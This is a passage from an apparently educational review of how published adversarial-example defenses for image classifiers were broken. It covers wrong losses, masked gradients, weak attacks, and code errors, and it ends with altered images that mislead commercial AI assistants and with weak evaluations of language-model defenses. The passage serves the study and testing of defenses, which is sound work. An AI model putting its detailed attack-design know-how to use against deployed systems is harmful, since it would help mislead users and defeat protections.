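| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, second version | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55% | 37% | Wrong loss |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% | None found |
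| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% | None found |

EMPIR did worse in the re-evaluation even though the attacker had only a third of the original budget. The network in the last row did slightly better, at 47%, probably because the attack was a little weaker than the one its designers used. The result doesn't mean the network was more robust than they thought.

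Under attack, the first four defenses, which don't use adversarial training, classified almost no pictures correctly. ME-Net and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training still classified about a third correctly, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training does better than either. They suspect that the attacks used in training were too weak to teach the networks to resist stronger ones.

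By contrast, the accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training was modest because its designers had already run a strong attack, and the re-evaluation lowered it by one point. The defense was also much less robust than ordinary adversarial training, which kept over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

### Why the original tests failed

In slides about the ICLR survey, Athalye and colleagues say that these papers reflect a serious effort and estimate that most spent about half their length on evaluation. The faults in their tests fall into five groups, and some tests had more than one.

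Some tests never attacked the defense itself. The paper on a Fourier filter for digits used adversarial images made for an unfiltered classifier and showed that the filter restored their correct labels. Students should learn to attack the complete defense after the last change to it. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the single run on test data at the end of an ordinary machine learning experiment.

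Masked gradients were the most common fault in the ICLR survey, and their signs can be easy to misread. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the gray-square attack leaves any classifier with about 10%. The paper cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against masking. Students should check how far accuracy falls as well as whether it falls.

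The opposite mistake is to treat the warning signs as a test that a defense can pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a trend of using the five signs from the ICLR survey this way and argue that they can't support a conclusive test. They focus on defenses that add random noise inside the network.

Other attacks stopped too early. The Ensemble Diversity paper listed many attacks, but three of them were closely related and took only ten steps each, so if one failed, the others were likely to fail too. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network. The main text didn't comment on this result, which was a clue that the attacks were too weak. A student whose simple idea beats the best known defense should first suspect the attack.

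A wrong loss is harder to spot because the attack can appear to be working. The second version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training scores each label with a separate network and picks the label with the highest score. Its designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong labels. If the right label scores 4 and the best wrong one scores 1, an attack that adds 5 to both raises the loss from 1 to 6, but the right label still wins 9 to 6. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the gap between a chosen wrong label and its strongest rival, which can't keep growing without changing the answer.

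Carlini and Wagner had to design a loss for a similar reason in 2017, when they attacked a digit classifier with a separate detector. They combined the two into one imaginary classifier with eleven labels. If m is the highest of the ten ordinary scores and d is the detector's output, which is positive for pictures it rejects, the eleventh score is

(d + 1) × m

With m = 8 and d = 0.5, the eleventh score is 12, so "adversarial" wins. With d = −0.5, it is 4, and the ordinary label wins. The method assumes that m is positive. An existing attack could then target a wrong digit among the eleven scores, and any success would fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a defense look much more robust than it was.

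The last group consists of errors in the code. The detector Turning a Weakness into a Strength came with two versions of PGD that differed only in their loss. At a budget of 0.1, one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other over 32%. The usual difference is a few percentage points, and Tramèr and colleagues traced this larger gap to a missing sign step in the code. The designers said they had left the step out on purpose, so "error" may be too strong, but readers who know PGD would have assumed it was there.

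Some explanations of why designers' own attacks failed remain guesses. One of the thirteen defenses detects adversarial speech recordings. Its designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that something was wrong. The designers hadn't released the attack code, so nobody could confirm what. When Tramèr and colleagues implemented the attack as the paper described it, it worked every time. The noise was only slightly louder than the noise needed to fool an undefended system, with a median peak of 46 rather than 41 on a scale of 65,536 levels. Students should hand in their attack code with their results, including for attacks that failed.

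### How far the record reaches

The record covers too few defenses to show that almost every published defense is worthless. The three white-box surveys broke 30 defenses, at least in part, and later studies add dozens more. Nobody has an exact total of defense papers, but Carlini and colleagues started from 1,652 candidates for their benchmark. If only half of those describe a defense, the 30 would still be less than 4%.

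Those 30 aren't a random sample either. Researchers who break a single defense often pick one that looks breakable, as Carlini did with Sabre because of its impossible figures. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs for variety, which suits a tutorial, but their thirteen breaks out of thirteen don't show how often defenses fail in general. Researchers are also less likely to publish failed attacks, so a defense that withstood a month of private effort may be missing from the record.

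Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one of the defenses they chose, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, to survive. They picked it partly because its designers seemed to have done everything right. Their attack lowered its accuracy, but not to zero, and doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point. Re-evaluators also need working code, which most defenses lack, and nobody knows whether the defenses without it are better or worse than the rest.

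The ICLR survey comes closest to giving a failure rate because it covered every paper of its kind at one conference. Seven of the nine defenses failed, or 78%. If we treat the nine as a random sample of similar papers from that time, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%. This range applies only to 2018, when a third of defenses faced adaptive attacks, and testing has improved since.

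The failure rate also depends on what one counts. Dozens of published defenses are variants of adversarial training, which tends to hold up. Surveys of distinct ideas include few of these variants, so counting papers instead of ideas would lower the rate. "Broken" also covers a range of outcomes, from 0% accuracy to the 55% that Defense-GAN kept. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the evidence for the defenses they attacked was inadequate, but they say explicitly that some of the techniques may have merit.

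### The defense that survived

Adversarial training is the clearest exception in the record. Athalye and colleagues couldn't break the version by Mądry and colleagues at all, and they offered it to the audience as a challenge in their slides. In another talk, Carlini named adversarial training as the first class of effective defenses, and his slide for the second class showed only a blank line.

Accuracy under attack has risen considerably since then. The 2018 survey measured 47% on CIFAR-10 for a network that AutoAttack later lowered to 44.04%. The leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench now keeps 73.71% under the strongest known attack. The share of images misclassified under attack has therefore fallen from about 56% to 26% in roughly eight years.

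Even the defenses that survive attacks leave much of the problem unsolved. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection when the attacker's changes are limited by a different measure of distance. The remaining error rate is also very high by the standards of other security fields. In the same talk, Carlini borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist David Evans. Cryptographers aim for an attack success rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ and consider a cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, the goal is about one half, and a defense is considered broken when the attack always succeeds. The best CIFAR-10 network has lowered the rate only to about a quarter.

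### Is the problem too narrow?

A student might reasonably object that this effort concerns small changes to every pixel. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and often have easier options. Even within the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. They describe resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

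The objection is somewhat weaker than it was. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that subtly altered pictures, made with attack methods about a decade old, could mislead leading commercial AI assistants about what the pictures showed. In hundreds of tests of two kinds of misuse, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. People can't see the change, which matters here because someone who asks an assistant about a picture assumes that both are seeing the same thing.

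Robustness also matters for scientific reasons. Carlini and colleagues point out in their evaluation guide that a classifier can beat people on ordinary pictures and still drop to random guessing under changes that would hardly bother a person. They treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy because this gap suggests that the classifier reaches its answers very differently from people.

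The main lesson of the record concerns how defenses are evaluated, and it also applies to attackers who work under different constraints. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 11 defenses against visible patches, such as a printed pattern that hides a person from a camera system. Adaptive attacks got past many of them. Some earlier papers had scored defenses by how accurately they located the patch, but the defense that did this best wasn't the one that protected the system best. Zheng and colleagues also found that complex or randomized defenses held up relatively well. Their robustness may be real, but these defenses are the hardest to attack properly, so this finding needs more testing than the others.

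Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in how researchers evaluate defenses for language models.

Rando and colleagues think that the newer problems are harder to study. An image attack has a fixed budget, a clear definition of success and a gradient to follow. With a language model, researchers may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, the attacker can write almost anything, and a company may update the model before anyone can repeat the test. They argue that if the field can't make progress on the well-defined problem, it has little hope of making progress on the vaguer ones.

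That doesn't quite follow, and their paper presents some counterarguments. A classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a language model might only have to avoid certain outputs, which some researchers consider an easier goal. Others say the field deliberately moved on from toy problems to the threats that matter. For coursework, though, the narrow problem has the advantage that a script can check the result. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes a person, who may lack the expertise, or another language model, which an attacker may also be able to fool.
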